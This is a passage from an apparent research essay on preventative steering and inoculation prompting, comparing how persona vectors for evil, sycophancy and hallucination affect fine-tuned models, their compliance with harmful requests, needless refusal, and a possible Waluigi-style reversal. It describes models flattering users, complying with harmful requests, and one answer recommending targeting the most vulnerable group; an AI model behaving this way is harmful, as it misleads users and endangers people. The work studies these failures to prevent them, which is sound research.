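On these assumptions, forbidding evil produces a model more evil than its training data. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal transfer. The model might learn only to ignore that particular prohibition, in which case its answers to ordinary prompts would change less. Or it might learn to disobey instructions in general, which would be a different problem from evil.

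There is some evidence for the first two rows. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers and colleagues, measured how strongly each training instruction brought out a behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model. In the sycophancy experiment, the only instructions that protected the model were ones that brought out extra sycophancy. But three instructions that brought out plenty of it protected the model poorly, so the relation is moderate.

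*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attaches prohibitions to clean training examples, whose answers obey them, and keeps the inoculation prompt for mixed examples that may teach the unwanted trait. When the answers already obey the prohibition, the model has little to learn, so this design doesn't test the last row of the table.

### Other behaviours that move with the trait

A vector can protect a model against a trait it was not built for. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen on evil data with the sycophancy vector, and on sycophantic data with the evil vector:

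| Training data | Vector added | Coefficient | Score for the trait in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | None | 0 | 91.7 |
| Evil | Evil | 1.5 | 44.5 |
| Evil | Sycophancy | 5 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | None | 0 | 94.1 |
| Sycophantic | Sycophancy | 1.5 | 56.2 |
| Sycophantic | Evil | 5 | 59.2 |

The evil vector protected considerably against sycophancy at a high dose, but the sycophancy vector protected little against evil. The two vectors have similar lengths, so the dose doesn't explain the difference. The angle between them doesn't explain it either, because it is the same in both directions. The gradients measured before training did predict the result. With the evil vector added, training pushed against each trait on that trait's data, while with the sycophancy vector added, it pushed against sycophancy but not against evil.

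The contrast sets may contribute to this. The evil vector compares an evil character with a plain helpful assistant, so it probably partly reflects a general willingness to leave the assistant role. For sycophancy, the contrast prompt asks for the opposite behavior. Both sets of answers therefore follow a special instruction, and that common element should largely cancel. If so, steering with the evil vector would block many kinds of departure from the ordinary assistant, including flattery. Extracting both vectors with the same kind of contrast prompt would test this.

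Preventative steering also changes how often models refuse harmful requests, and the hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, the largest drop in compliance on HarmBench was in Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 91% of requests after fine-tuning on fabricated answers without steering and 6% with it. Fine-tuning the same model on sycophantic answers without steering led to only 48% compliance, so the fabricated answers had weakened its refusals unusually severely, which left more room for the vector to reduce compliance.

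How careful the models seem depends on the benchmark. On the harmful requests in another collection, XSTest, compliance levelled off at 37–43%. The tests left out XSTest's harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A study looking for inversion would have to include them, because needless refusal is the obvious opposite of harmful compliance. The models cannot have refused everything, since their coherence and MMLU scores held up.

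If overshoot works like subtraction, side effects should reverse along with the trait. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports such a reversal at inference. Adding a sycophancy vector made harmful requests more likely to succeed, and subtracting it made them less likely to, by roughly the same amount.

Preventative steering with the sycophancy vector should then lower harmful compliance. On HarmBench, compliance fell from 20% to 14% in Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 48% in Qwen2.5-14B, and rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors came from different data, and each training result is a single run, but the sign of a side effect at inference does not seem to reliably predict its sign after training.

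### How far the result depends on the prompt

Most of the evil that remained after preventative steering depended on the training prompt, and the same can be true of other defences. Switching to Qwen's standard system prompt lowered the evil score by an average of 51.1 points for models trained on evil data with prompts that requested sycophancy, but by only 5.3 points for a model trained with a random vector. How strong a defence looks can therefore depend on the system prompt used to test it, even when the defence targets the wrong trait.

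Individual answers also vary widely around the average score. Under the training prompt, 30% of the answers from the model trained with the evil vector scored 50 or more for evil. When asked how it would handle conflicts between groups, the same model once recommended addressing the concerns of marginalised groups (a score of 0) and once recommended targeting the most vulnerable group first (a score of 90). Neither answer resembles an opposite of evil. The model seems to switch between roughly ordinary behaviour and the behaviour in its training data, and the system prompt affects how often it does each.

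The same caution applies to overshoot. If the model partly associates its new behaviour with the training context, it might score 0 for sycophancy under one system prompt but higher under another. Repeating the medical runs with several system prompts would show whether the model's default has changed.

### The direction of the reversal and the Waluigi effect

Preventative steering pushes a model towards evil during training and produces a less evil model, but this only superficially resembles the reversal that the Waluigi effect predicts. Developers push the activations towards evil, while training pushes the weights away from it. Once the vector is removed, the model behaves as its weights have learned to. It is less evil because training pushed its weights in that direction, so explaining the result doesn't require a hidden character.

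The Waluigi effect instead predicts that pushing the weights away from evil makes evil easier to bring out. Subtracting the evil vector during training would look more like this effect, since developers would aim for a good model and get a bad one. But that model should behave badly even on ordinary questions, whereas a Waluigi should seem good until something provokes it.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that inoculated behaviours can return, but this doesn't establish whether preventative steering turns a trait into its opposite. Those models had trained on examples of the behaviour, so they could bring it back because they had learned it. The Waluigi effect requires that training a model against evil make it better at being evil.

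The medical runs are a better starting point because their data contain no evil answers. Researchers could train three copies of a model on its own answers, one with the evil vector, one with a random vector of the same length, and one with no vector. They could then give all three copies and the original model the same hostile prompts and role-play requests. If the copy trained with the evil vector scored 0 on ordinary questions but became evil more readily than the others on these prompts, that would support the Waluigi effect. If it became evil less readily, that would be evidence against the effect.

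Testing for a two-ended scale would require rating the same models for needless contradiction, professed ignorance, moralising and pessimism, which neither study did. Grant and colleagues scored the trait in the training data and the coherence of the answers, while the medical runs were scored on the traits and MMLU. Sycophancy and hallucination after the medical runs are the best places to look for a reversal, since both scores had fallen to about 0 and the model still worked. If larger coefficients then made the model contradict true statements more often while its answers stayed fluent, that would be the first direct evidence that preventative steering can invert one of these traits.
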